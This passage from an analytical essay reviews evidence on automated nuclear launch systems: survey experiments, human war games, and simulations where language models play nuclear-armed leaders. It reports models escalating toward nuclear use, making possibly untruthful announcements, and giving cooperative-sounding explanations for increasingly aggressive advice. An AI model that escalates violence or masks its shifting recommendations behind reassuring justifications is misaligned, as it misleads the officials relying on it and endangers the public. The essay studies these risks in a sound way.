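The results for members of parliament matter most, because these respondents are closest to the people a Russian leader would be trying to frighten. The politicians put the chance of a nuclear launch at about 39% whether Putin or a computer was in control, yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support attacking when the computer was in control. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they were less sure of their estimate for the machine, or thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Both explanations are guesses, and the sample was small.

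The experiment gives a leader some reason to build such a system, but not a strong one. Most of the gain came from making the nuclear threat explicit. In the first experiment, 35% of people thought a launch likely after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Explicit threats also made people see Russia as more dangerous and want to spend more on defence, so they have drawbacks even when they work.

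In the scenario, British and American intelligence also confirmed that the automated system existed, so participants could be certain of it. A real government would have to persuade its enemies that it had such a system. It might manage this without building one, since the effect depends on enemies believing that the system exists.

The participants in the experiment did not have to live with the risk of the machine making a mistake, which seems to have put Soviet planners off a fully automatic version. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems. Their experiment did not vary whether NATO had an automated system of its own, so it is not evidence on whether American restraint would make Russia more or less likely to build one.

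### War games with people

In a war game, players take the roles of leaders or commanders and make a series of decisions as a crisis develops. They usually know more than survey respondents and have longer to think, and they face an opponent.

Schwartz and Horowitz summarise a series of war games that bears on automated launch systems. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran the games with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Some groups could hack the other side's nuclear command system, and many of them did. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. That range alone does not show that the hacking caused the attacks, because groups without the ability might also have launched nuclear attacks.

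The players' willingness to hack is the more useful finding. A launch system that runs entirely on software gives an enemy more to attack, and fear of the consequences did not stop these players from attacking it. Because this danger falls on the system's owner, Russia and China have a reason to keep officers in charge whatever the United States does.

When the American military tried replacing war-game players with computers decades ago, play became more "rational" but involved more use of nuclear weapons, according to Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in *Human vs. Machine*. This may be because the computer models counted lost forces and territory but not the horror of nuclear war.

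### Language models in the role of leaders

Researchers now give the same roles to large language models, though much of the early work used models that are long out of date. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) simulated eight imaginary countries dealing with one another, with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 or Llama 2 running all eight in each simulation. All the models escalated at first, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, though peaceful actions were more common. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis over the Taiwan Strait and found the models significantly more aggressive.

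The best recent study, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, truthfully or not. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

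No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. Schwartz and Horowitz found the opposite in Britain, where a more frightening threat made people more willing to back down. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare, but the models showed little sign of the reluctance to use any nuclear weapon that has restrained human leaders since 1945.

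Deadlines had a large effect on the results. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, and it became much more willing to use nuclear weapons as time ran out. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. Every game ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to fight on, whereas a human leader could decide that winning was not worth it.

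Payne and a colleague had earlier tested models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, collecting nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's model exploited opponents that cooperated. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile opponents and did badly as a result, while Anthropic's adapted to each opponent. A researcher who asked these models whether a rival would exploit restraint would therefore get an answer that depended on which company had trained them, so the games are evidence about the models but not about China or Russia.

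*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students at American universities who had played countries or organisations in four crises, including one over Taiwan. The models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus, received the same briefings and choices as the students. They picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students about as often as the models did in the second round.

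The students are a weak standard, since a different group might have chosen differently. But all six models chose more severe actions in the second round, and mostly justified them in terms of cooperation and stability. An official who read only a model's explanations could miss that its advice was becoming more aggressive. Qwen, the only Chinese model, escalated least between rounds, but a model's choices are not evidence of how its country's leader would act.

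These simulations are better evidence of how AI advisers would behave than of how human leaders would. Strategic Command already uses AI to interpret data, and the Chinese military has asked for software to advise its commanders. If such software tends to recommend escalation, it endangers the state that relies on it, which gives that state its own reason to limit the software. To find out, a government would have to test the software in conditions close to a real crisis, and Payne's results suggest that simply adding a deadline could make an earlier test misleading.

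*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, and that no arms control agreement could be enforced between countries that relied on such models. The first claim is sound, but the second is too strong, because an agreement binds governments, which can still require a person to approve a launch or an attack. The agreement would be at risk if those people routinely approved whatever the software recommended.
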